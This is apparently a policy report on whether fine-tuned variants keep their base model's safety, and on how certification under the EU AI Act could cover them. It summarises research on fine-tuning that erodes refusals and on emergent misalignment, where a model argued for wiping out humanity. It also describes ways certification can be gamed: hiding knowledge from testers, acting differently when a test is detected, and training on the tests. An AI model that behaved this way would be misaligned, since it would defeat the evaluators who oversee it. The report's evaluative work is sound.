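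Nearly all the controlled experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which researchers can train cheaply and repeatedly. The most capable models are much larger, and their developers put more work into safety training. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital simulation, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open ones. Among the open models, the larger and more recent ones did better. Applying a percentage from a model with one billion parameters to a frontier model would be a mistake.

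The underlying problem isn't limited to small models, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed commercial model, became less safe after training on harmless data. People have also deliberately removed the safeguards of larger models, such as GPT-4 in the experiment described earlier. Fraser and colleagues cite another experiment in which Llama 2-Chat models with up to 70 billion parameters went from refusing all unsafe instructions to refusing about 1%. These models are all several generations old. The experiments show that size and commercial development didn't prevent the problem in the past, but they don't show how large it is in the best models of late 2026.

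Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results weakly suggest that larger models lose less of their safety in fine-tuning. On average, both of their 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often at the end of training as before it, while the smallest model gave them more often. But the study tested only two sizes of Llama and two of Qwen, which is too few to establish a trend, and all four models are far smaller than frontier models.

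The choice of variants also limits what the studies can show. Han and Takahashi typically picked three or four fine-tunes for each base by reading model cards, and deliberately included models with harmful training data or no refusals. This works well for finding out what can go wrong, but not for measuring how common such problems are on Hugging Face. Laboratory studies have a different bias, because they mostly use a few public datasets and LoRA. Khan and colleagues included widely used medical and legal models, which makes their sample more relevant to what hospitals and law firms install.

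A few clear counterexamples are still enough to reject a rule that every variant keeps its base's safety behaviour. A larger study, with a random sample of real fine-tunes and controlled fine-tuning of frontier models, would be needed to estimate how often a frontier model's variants lose that behaviour. Developers that offer fine-tuning through an API are well placed to run this study, since they hold both the base and thousands of variants and can test them under the same conditions.

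### What this means for grouping by base

Grouping variants by base model is still useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities. If evaluators find a dangerous capability in a base model, they should presume that its variants have it too. They can then concentrate on variants that may have gained new ones, such as the coding variant and the merge.

For refusals, truthfulness and clinical judgement, evaluators should treat the base model's results only as a starting point for partial pooling. The differences between random seeds show that even a narrower category, such as all medical LoRA fine-tunes of Base A, would contain models with different levels of safety. The evaluator therefore needs to test the exact file the hospital will install.

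A basic comparison is affordable. Running 440 harmful requests three times on both Base A and the medical variant would produce 2,640 answers for an automated judge to score. The hospital group could add harmless requests, clinical cases with contradictory information, and tests in each language its patients use. It should use the same prompts, settings and judge for both models, and have people read a sample of the answers. If the results are still similar, the group will have good evidence that the variant kept the tested behaviours, but it will need to repeat the comparison when it retrains the variant.

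## Whether the type or size of a modification predicts its effect on safety

Evaluators could test fewer variants if they could predict a modification's effect on safety from its type or size. A class such as "medical fine-tunes" saves work only if its members' safety changes in similar ways, so that results for a few apply to the rest. A compute threshold helps only if larger modifications are usually riskier. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that variants differ a great deal, but other experiments test the effects of type and size more directly.

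### The subject of the training data

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, describe SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing the damage that fine-tuning does to refusals. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five fields, with the same LoRA settings and one pass through the data each time. They then measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points:

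| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fine-tuning on maths had little effect on any of the models, while fine-tuning on general instructions lowered refusal rates by at least 26 percentage points in all of them. Fine-tuning on code had no consistent effect. The smaller Llama went from refusing 78.1% of harmful requests to refusing 13.6%, but Qwen hardly changed, so grouping models by whether they were fine-tuned on code would put both in the same class.

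Seth and colleagues tested three fields on all four models. By a rough calculation, the field accounts for about half of the variation in those twelve results, and the base model for a quarter. The remaining quarter comes from chance and from particular combinations, such as code with the smaller Llama. Sorting the results into three equal groups at random would account for about 18% on average, so knowing the field does help predict the result. But Seth and colleagues used one dataset per field and ran each combination once, so their results can't show whether two coding datasets would have the same effect.

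Fine-tuning on maths can make a model's answers more harmful, even though maths looks like the best candidate for a low-risk class. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned another Qwen model, Qwen3 1.7B, on 100 randomly chosen school maths problems. An automated judge then rated its answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The average rose from 1.24 to 3.42 with full fine-tuning and to 3.63 with LoRA. The same problems barely affected Llama 3.2 3B, whose average went from 1.11 to 1.38 with full fine-tuning and to 1.10 with LoRA.

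Evaluators also can't tell from a variant's performance at its intended job whether fine-tuning has made it less safe. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs.

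Seth and colleagues also trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on generally harmful requests fell by only 4 points. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from an already high 66.7% to 95.8%. A general benchmark would have missed this increase. They advise developers to measure each model they deploy instead of using its field to predict how its safety has changed, and their table supports this advice.

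### Language and personal information

A regulator could try to make the classes more precise by asking for more detail about the data. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* tests one such detail, the language. Its researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to generate 1,000 harmless examples in English and translate them into eight other languages, so the content was nearly the same each time. The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests in English, averaged over three random seeds:

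| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Fine-tuning on Hindi data more than doubled Gemma's compliance with harmful requests and more than halved Qwen's. Qwen's apparent improvement may be a loss of quality, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests. The changes were smaller in models with three or four billion parameters, but their direction still varied. A regulator who knows the language of the data but not the base model can't tell whether to expect safety to improve or decline.

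Whether the training data contains personal information may be a more useful predictor. Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned models on 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking service, with and without the personal information they contained. Refusals declined most in the models trained with that information. Those models also leaked personal details, sometimes in answers to unrelated philosophical questions. Swapping the two speakers' roles in the data reduced the leaks but didn't reliably restore refusals.

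These runs had the same field, method and amount of data, so a form that asked only about those would have put all the models in one class. Asking whether the data contained personal information would have separated them, and an honest developer can answer that easily. But removing the information only limits the damage, so it wouldn't justify an exemption from testing.

### Small modifications with large effects

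The 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed that very small fine-tunes can weaken refusals. Later researchers found that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. In a 2024 experiment, He and colleagues looked for harmless examples that would change a model's weights in much the same way as harmful ones (cited in Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, *Follow the Gradient*, 2026). Many of the examples they selected were lists or maths questions. After the model was trained on 100 of them, more than 70% of attacks succeeded, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

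Springer and colleagues used the same kind of selection on the Alpaca dataset. With full fine-tuning, 100 selected examples raised Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70, while 100 random ones raised it to 1.76. With LoRA, the selected examples left the score almost unchanged, at 1.18. The same number of examples therefore had different effects depending on the combination of training method and data.

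The size of a modification does affect safety when everything else stays the same. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples. On a scale where higher is safer, the model scored 3.8 after training on the smallest dataset and −0.3 after training on the largest. Even the largest run was far below the threshold in the EU's one-third rule. If the examples average 200 tokens, 50,000 of them repeated ten times come to 100 million tokens, whereas developers pre-train on trillions.

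The size of a model's internal change doesn't predict the effect on safety much better than compute does. In five of the six models in the language study, training on English data caused the largest shift in the internal representations that separate harmful from harmless requests, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original level of compliance. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance, while in the larger Gemma and Qwen models, small shifts came with more refusals.

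### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A narrow modification can also change behaviour far outside its subject, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on only insecure code. When asked about topics unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

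The apparent purpose of the code mattered. Reddy and colleagues reported that models didn't show the same effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. Training on two datasets of similar programs can therefore have very different effects, and grouping the modifications by field, method or size would not separate them.

Researchers have since caused emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice, by rewarding them for cheating on harmless tasks, and with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter has about 8,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as an adapter of the typical rank of 16. A rule that exempted variants with few changed parameters would therefore miss some of these models.

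Other results suggest that the effect is less general than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 open models and found it consistently in only 2. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did produce the effect, but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, which makes it harder to predict from a description of the modification.

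Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to measure the effect more carefully. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause it, then used 3,202 questions and prompts to test for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They excluded questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is only doing what it learned when it gives more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused the effect rather than fine-tuning itself.

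Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways, so even a class defined by outcome, such as "misaligned variants", could include models that need different tests and safeguards.

Part of the outcome also depends on the base model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training, and could use the recordings to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. An evaluator who knows the base model well may therefore be able to guess where its variants will fail, which isn't possible from knowing only that a variant belongs to a class covering many base models.

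### How harmless training reduces safety

Springer and colleagues explain the unpredictability geometrically. A model's weights can change in billions of directions, but its refusals seem to depend mainly on a few of them. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would almost always move them very little along these few. With 100 sensitive directions among 3 billion, movement along them would make up only about one 30-millionth of the squared distance.

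But fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random or in a straight line. Each step changes the direction of the next, so the path can bend towards the sensitive directions even if it started at right angles to them. Let t be the training time and x the distance moved along the sensitive directions. Under Springer and colleagues' assumptions, early in training:

x grows with t²

loss of safety grows with x², and so with t⁴

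Doubling the training time would then multiply the loss by 16. This could explain why a model can seem unaffected at first and then quickly lose its refusals. But the result holds only if the path bends enough. Springer and colleagues confirmed experimentally that a few directions dominate, but measuring the bending takes too much computation. Their results also include LoRA runs that left Llama as safe as before, so harmless training doesn't always reduce safety.

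Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on harmful examples and another on safety data, and used the resulting weight changes to define a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked its weights, which moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while this movement was fastest, then dropped below 1 after the movement had slowed.

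Wang and colleagues found the same drift in two other models, though one of them lost safety more steadily on one dataset. Shifting a model's weights in the danger direction without further training also made it less safe, which suggests that the drift causes at least part of the decline.

If these accounts are right, the amount of training that makes a variant unsafe depends on the direction of the change and how much of it the base model can tolerate, so no single threshold applies to every variant. The geometric picture is disputed, though. Seth and colleagues cite research that found no clean separation between changes that affect safety and changes that affect capability. If the two overlap, some useful training will unavoidably affect the model's refusals.

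A better measure of size would be how much the model's answers change. *SAFE-DRIFT* limits the average KL divergence D, a measure of the difference between the base model's and the variant's answer probabilities, on a chosen set of prompts. The probability of an unwanted answer can then rise by at most √(D/2) on average across those prompts. If D is 0.02, the average increase is at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee an increase of at most 1 point, D must be no more than 0.0002.

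*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that an average can still hide serious failures. An average increase of 1 point could be an increase of 10 points on a tenth of the prompts, with no change on the rest. Measuring D also requires running both models, so it is a form of testing and can't replace testing.

### Scores for training data

Since the choice of examples matters so much, researchers have tried to score them before training. Wang and colleagues calculate how one training step on an example would change the weights. The score is higher the more this change points in the danger direction, and lower the more it points in the safety direction. To check the scores, they ranked the examples in the Dolly dataset, took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

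| Model | Highest scores | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

These are large differences for equal amounts of harmless data from one source. The success rate fell at every step in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction that Wang and colleagues tried. *DataShield* (2026) reports similar results for another scoring method, and models trained on the 1,000 examples that method scored lowest were safer than the original models.

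The scores predict which data is riskier much better than they predict how unsafe a particular model will become. Wang and colleagues found that scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-parameter version, but the success rate of attacks on the larger model ranged only from 28.9% to 2.0%. With full fine-tuning of the smaller model, it ranged from 10.7% to 2.6%. A regulator therefore couldn't set one cut-off score and expect it to indicate the same level of risk for every base model and fine-tuning method.

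Reddy and colleagues tested whether such a score could link insecure code to the misbehaviour it causes. They took 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar but secure ones, and scored each by how closely the effect of training on it resembled the effect of training on a misaligned model's harmful answers. For a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure program scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The method requires harmful answers from a model that has already become misaligned, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

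Scoring is more convincing as a way to improve data. Reddy and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of a public collection of 939,343 training examples. This reduced the success rate of one automated attack by up to 22% across three model families, with little or no loss of ability. Scoring the whole collection took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

Springer and colleagues instead score the final weights by how far they have moved along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the risky datasets from the benign ones, but not the 100 selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. This is a serious limitation because LoRA is the cheapest way for private users to fine-tune a large model.

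### What each predictor could support

The evidence supports a high-risk class better than a low-risk one. When Springer and colleagues trained their two models on openly harmful examples, the harmfulness score was at least 3.98 in all four runs. Benign data produced scores from 1.10 to 3.63. Regulators can therefore reasonably presume that a variant is unsafe if its maker trained it on harmful material or deliberately removed its refusals, however small the change, but they can't presume that a variant is safe just because its data looked harmless.

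Evaluators with limited time could still use the field of training to decide what to test first. They would start with variants trained on general instructions and leave those trained on maths until last, based on Seth and colleagues' results. For the same reason, it would be useful for a registration form to include the language of the training data and whether it includes personal information.

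A company can use compute to decide when to test a model again. If it keeps training the model on similar data, it should expect the drift to grow, and could repeat its safety tests each time the total compute doubles. A compute threshold below which no testing is required would be unsafe if it exempted ordinary fine-tunes.

Data scores would suit developers that offer fine-tuning through an API, since they hold both the weights and the customer's data. They could flag risky uploads and test the resulting models more thoroughly. Regulators would find the scores harder to use on downloaded models, because most makers don't publish their data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also use the scores to find the harmless-looking examples that do the most damage.

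### A study that would settle the question

A better study would compare the variation within each class with the variation between classes. Researchers could fine-tune six base models on four datasets from each of five fields, using three random seeds for each combination. That would produce 360 models, about as many as the 357 in the language study. A second set trained on ten times as much data would show whether the size of a modification also helps predict its effect on safety.

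The researchers would calculate how much each model's refusals changed from its base model, then work out how much of the variation comes from the field, the choice of dataset within a field, the base model and the random seed. If the effects of two medical datasets typically differ as much as those of a medical dataset and a coding one, "medical" isn't a useful class.

The spread within each class matters more to a regulator than the average. Suppose a drop of more than 10 points in refusals is unacceptable, and two classes both average a 3-point drop, with results that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 3 points in the first class and 15 points in the second, about 1% of models in the first and 32% in the second will drop too far. Spot checks might be enough for the first class, but every model in the second would need a test.

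Finally, the researchers should test their classes on a random sample of public variants that they didn't use to define the classes. If the classes predict the safety changes in that sample no better than the average change for each base model does, regulators shouldn't use them to decide which variants can skip testing.

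## How grouping determines what a safety certificate covers

If neither the subject nor the size of a modification shows that a variant is safe, a certificate for one model can't automatically cover the models that people make from it. The certifier has to state what the certificate covers and which changes end it. The EU has detailed rules on this for AI systems, but not for models.

### What the EU certifies

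An AI system is the product that people use. It may contain one or more models, along with an interface, instructions, filters and links to other software. *Article 3*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of part of the AI Act, defines conformity assessment as the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

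Base A is a general-purpose model, so it can't get an EU certificate. Its developer has the provider duties described earlier, which only the European Commission enforces. A vendor that advertised a product as "built on EU-certified Base A" would be citing a certificate that doesn't exist.

Suppose the hospital group sells other hospitals a diagnostic assistant built on its medical variant. If medical-device law requires an outside body to assess the assistant, it also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The assessment then covers the assistant and the variant inside it, but not Base A or any other product made from Base A.

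According to the amended text of *Article 43* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers assess their own systems for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Providers of biometric systems can also do this if they have fully applied official standards. Otherwise, they need an assessment by a notified body, which is an outside organisation approved by a member state. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law. Much of what people call AI certification in the EU will therefore be a provider's own declaration.

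### When a change ends the assessment

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, examines what happens when a high-risk system changes. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose project had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change to a system already on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it does either of two things:

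- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it.

The Act's explanatory text sets a lower threshold than the definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, and the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, uses the same words. The difference matters because almost any fine-tune may affect a model's robustness, but only a test can show whether it did. A recital can't override an article, so the definition should prevail. A cautious provider would still test every new fine-tune and seek a new assessment unless the results rule out a material change.

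Schnurr notes that under the Commission's Blue Guide, a manufacturer reassessing a modified product needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. If the hospital group retrains its assistant but keeps the same access controls and record-keeping, it can reuse the evidence on those. It can reuse less of the evidence on the model's behaviour, since fine-tuning can affect behaviour unrelated to the subject of the training data.

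Schnurr illustrates the unclear cases with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the employer also uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether the modification is substantial if the employer extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. It is also unclear if the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version.

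In that last case, two EU groupings can lead to opposite results. If Base A's developer updates the model behind its API, the old and new versions count as the same model under the lifecycle rule. But a recruitment tool that runs on Base A may count as a new system and need a new assessment.

### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn after release does not need reassessment for changes that the provider determined before the first assessment. The provider must describe these changes to the system and its performance in the technical documentation.

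The recital describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, so the exception may not cover retraining that the hospital group's engineers do by hand every three months. They can still rely on the general definition, because it excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. A plan that says only "we will retrain the model" shouldn't be enough, since nobody could have assessed the result.

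Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broader definition requires more evidence at the start but fewer reassessments later. A provider could abuse this by listing every kind of fine-tune it might want, so the assessor should accept only changes whose effects the provider has tested or can limit.

Small updates can also add up to a large one. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor changes has become substantial, though he warns this would raise providers' costs. The check would cost less if the provider always compared the latest version with the version originally assessed, as with safe reference models.

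Even an unchanged system can become less safe if another system feeds it different data. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate surgical risk and another to watch for deterioration after the operation. The second system sets its alarm level based on the first one's estimates. If the first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, the second may start to miss patients in danger.

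### Dates and the grace period

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't postpone the section containing Article 43, but this has little practical effect because there are no requirements to assess a system against until those dates.

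The amendments also clarify that if a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling other units of the same "type and model" without an assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The grace period creates another grouping problem. By selling one copy of its assistant in July 2028, the hospital group could exempt later copies from the AI Act's high-risk rules, though not from medical-device law. If it then fine-tunes a separate copy for each customer, a regulator has to decide whether all of them are the same type and model. The recital that explains the grace period doesn't mention fine-tuning. The grace period also gives the hospital group a reason to keep selling an old model when a safer one is available.

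### One certificate for the base

A certifier could design a scheme in three main ways. The first is to issue a single certificate for Base A. The certifier would run the worst-case test described earlier, using a copy of the model that does not refuse requests. The certificate would state the highest level of help the testers obtained, the methods they used and how much effort they put in.

Such a certificate could cover dangerous capabilities across most of the family, but not refusals or clinical judgement, because makers of variants can change both. It should lapse if Base A's developer starts a new pre-training run, if better methods reveal more capability than the testers found, or if a variant proves more capable than the version they tested.

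A developer could game the test by training the model to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. The certifier would see low scores, but a small fine-tune would later make the knowledge accessible again. The certifier should therefore do its own fine-tuning before testing. Makers of variants could also misuse the label. For example, the maker of a merged model could truthfully say that the merge contains a certified model, and many buyers would assume that someone had tested the merge.

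### One certificate for each variant

The certifier could instead test one exact file with the instructions, filters and settings that its users will have. The certificate would include the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so anyone with the file can check whether it is the certified one.

This certificate gives a buyer the most information, but it lapses whenever the maker changes the weights or any of the listed settings. If the hospital group adapted its assistant to the local guidelines of 20 hospitals and retrained each copy four times a year, it would need 80 full assessments a year. The certifier would also need information about Base A that only its developer has. For high-risk systems, the Act requires suppliers of components to agree in writing to provide necessary information, and in July the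 European Union added fines for suppliers that fail to do so.

The hospital group could get an unsafe model certified by training many nearly identical variants and submitting them until one passed. If an unsafe variant has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A certifier can prevent this by recording every attempt, using new test questions each time and applying a stricter passing standard to repeat applications. A company that offers its model only through an API could also secretly replace the certified file, so the certifier would need to inspect the company's servers or test the live service unannounced.

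### A family certificate with stated limits

A family certificate covers future variants that stay within limits the certifier has tested. For the hospital group, these might be:

- every version starts from the same Base A file, not from the previous fine-tune;
- the engineers use LoRA at rank 16 and at most 5 million tokens of training data;
- the data consists of reviewed clinical guidelines and contains no patient records;
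- the purpose, languages, instructions and filters stay the same;
- each version passes a fixed set of safety tests before release.

The certifier would first test several versions near these limits, including some trained on data it had chosen as likely to cause problems. The hospital group would then run the release tests on all 80 versions a year, and the certifier would retest a random sample. A version that exceeded a limit or failed a release test would lose its cover. If a version passed the release tests but failed the certifier's retest, the certifier should suspend the whole certificate, because the other versions passed the same release tests.

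Random checks alone wouldn't be enough. If one of the 80 versions is dangerous and the certifier tests 20 at random, it has only a 25% chance of picking the dangerous one. Every version therefore needs its own release test, even if the test is short.

The hospital group could game this scheme by proposing limits that sound strict but still allow unsafe changes. For example, a limit on the number of training tokens still allows fine-tuning on a small dataset that weakens the model's refusals. The group could also train on the release tests, so the certifier should keep some of the questions secret.

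The three schemes would cover Base A's family as follows:

| Variant | Certificate for Base A | Certificate for the exact file | Hospital group's family certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Dangerous capabilities only | Covered until the file or settings change | Covered within the limits and after passing the release tests |
| Coding | Dangerous capabilities, unless its new skills exceed what the certifier tested | Needs its own | Not covered |
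| Quantised copy | Dangerous capabilities only | Needs its own | Not covered, because an outsider made it |
| Merge with Base B | Not covered, because Base B may add capabilities | Would probably fail on refusals | Not covered |
| Weakened refusals | Dangerous capabilities only | Would fail on refusals | Not covered |

The family certificate seems best for a company that makes many similar variants and controls all of them. It wouldn't suit variants that outside developers make from a downloaded model, because the certifier couldn't enforce the limits.

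### Vehicle types and engine families

Other industries already certify families of products. EU vehicle approval, under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, groups vehicles at three levels. Passenger cars of the same "type" share a manufacturer and the essential parts of the body structure. Within a type, cars of the same "variant" also share features such as the kind of engine and the number of driven axles. Within a variant, cars of the same "version" also share finer details, including maximum loaded weight and engine power.

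The approval authority normally has a representative vehicle tested, but it can agree to test one that combines the most unfavourable features. If the manufacturer later changes the design, the authority can revise the approval without new tests, extend it after new tests, or require a new approval. An AI certifier could likewise treat Base A as the type, the hospital's fine-tunes as a variant and the four-bit copy as a version.

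The system's best-known failure was Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which became public in 2015. About 11 million of the company's diesel cars had software that detected when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions only then. The grouping was sound, but the tests didn't show how any car in the group behaved on the road. AI certifiers face a similar problem because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

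US emissions rules group engines into families that should have similar emissions throughout their useful lives. For off-road diesel engines, the criteria include the fuel, cooling system, cylinder dimensions and exhaust treatment. The manufacturer normally tests the configuration that injects the most fuel per cylinder in each cycle at maximum torque. If engineering judgement suggests that another configuration is more likely to exceed a limit, the manufacturer must test that one instead. It can reuse the previous year's data if nothing relevant to emissions has changed.

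This system failed in a similar way. In 1998, the US government settled with seven manufacturers over 1.3 million heavy-duty diesel truck engines. The engines met the limits in the laboratory, but during motorway driving their software switched to a setting that used less fuel but polluted more. Testing the worst configuration doesn't help if the product behaves differently outside the test.

### Medical software and chemicals

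The closest precedent for planned fine-tuning is the "predetermined change control plan" of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises both together. The plan describes each intended change, its benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain and test the model. Later updates that follow the plan don't need a new submission. The group is therefore defined by a list of specific changes to one device within its intended use.

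US law also limits chains of comparisons. If another manufacturer wants to show that its device is equivalent to one with such a plan, it must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan. An AI certifier should adopt the same rule for families of fine-tunes.

The FDA has been misled by relying on similarity before, though under an older procedure rather than these plans. It cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant without requiring a clinical trial because it judged the implant similar to earlier ones. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010 after an unusually high number of patients needed further surgery. Each comparison in the chain of earlier implants may have looked reasonable, but the final device combined features that nobody had properly tested together in patients.

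The EU chemicals law REACH lets companies group substances whose structure makes their properties likely to be similar or to follow a regular pattern. A company can then use test results from some members of the group to predict the properties of another. The company must explain why the structural similarity matters for the hazard being predicted, and the results must be good enough for classifying the substance or assessing its risks.

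Hexane is a well-known exception. Pentane, hexane and heptane are chains of five, six and seven carbon atoms, and many of their properties change gradually along the series. But the body converts n-hexane into a substance that damages nerves, while the other two are far less harmful to nerves. Estimating hexane's toxicity from pentane and heptane would therefore miss its most important hazard.

### Where the comparison breaks down

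Engineers can find the worst engine in a family because they know roughly how each feature affects emissions. The experiments described earlier showed that fine-tuning is much less predictable. A certifier can test the variant with the most training data or the highest LoRA rank, but can't assume it is the least safe.

Some groups of variants resemble an engine family more than others. Quantised copies of one file differ mainly in the rounding method and the number of bits per weight, so a certifier could test the most heavily rounded copy and a few others to see whether safety changes steadily with the amount of rounding. Fine-tunes that use the same reviewed dataset but different random seeds also form a fairly narrow group. The group "medical fine-tunes of Base A" is much too broad, because the training data could be anything from dosage tables to patients' conversations.

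Another difference is that a car manufacturer makes every car of its type and must show that they continue to match the approved design, while Base A's developer does not control the variants that other people make. The FDA's plans avoid this problem because they cover only the manufacturer's own updates. A family certificate for AI should likewise cover only the developer's own variants.

A company can run the same automated tests on every fine-tune at little cost, whereas an engine plant can't test every engine as thoroughly as the one it submitted for certification. AI certifiers should therefore rely less than engine regulators do on testing the worst-case member of a group, and more on testing each fine-tune before release.

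### Checking a claimed parent

Certificates for a base model or a model family depend on ancestry, and a maker may be wrong or dishonest about which model it started from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check a model's parentage from its answers alone. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a variant's answers should match its parent's more often than those of unrelated models. No fixed percentage of matches proves descent, because the percentage depends on how heavily the maker changed the model. The tester instead compares how often the variant's answers match the claimed parent's with how often they match those of a set of unrelated control models.

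Suppose a certifier gives 1,000 prompts to the medical variant, Base A and ten unrelated models, and records the next word each one chooses. The variant agrees with Base A on 620 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 540. The difference is 8 percentage points, which is about 3.6 times its standard error of 2.2 points. With ten comparisons, the certifier needs a ratio of about 2.6 to keep the overall chance of a false match near 5%, so the result supports the maker's claim. With only 100 prompts and the same percentages, the ratio would be just over 1, which is too low to support the claim.

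In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the models the test identified as derived really were. It found 80–90% of all derived models. At that rate, the test would fail to confirm the parent for 10 to 20 of every 100 honest makers, so a failed test isn't proof of fraud. Base A is also a hundred times larger than the largest models in those trials.

Tests that depend on a model's exact wording can also become unreliable when someone changes the prompt, the deployment or the model itself. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent method, instead reduces the model's answers to a limited set of decisions and checks whether the variant has inherited its parent's pattern of choices. In the paper's experiments, this separated related from unrelated models better and more consistently than earlier methods across several model families and types of modification.

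A certifier can often do better by asking for the weights, which allow comparisons like those in *Witness Overlap*, described earlier. If the maker says it used LoRA at rank 16, the certifier can also subtract Base A's weights from the variant's. For each adapted matrix, the difference should be sBA, whose rank is at most 16 apart from small rounding errors. A much higher rank would show that the maker did something else.

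Neither kind of test reveals what data the maker used or whether the variant is safe. A provenance test can rule out a certificate by showing that the variant has a different parent, but a certifier still needs safety tests to show that the certificate applies. A distilled student may also answer like its teacher without sharing its weights, so a test that relies only on answers could wrongly identify the teacher as its parent.

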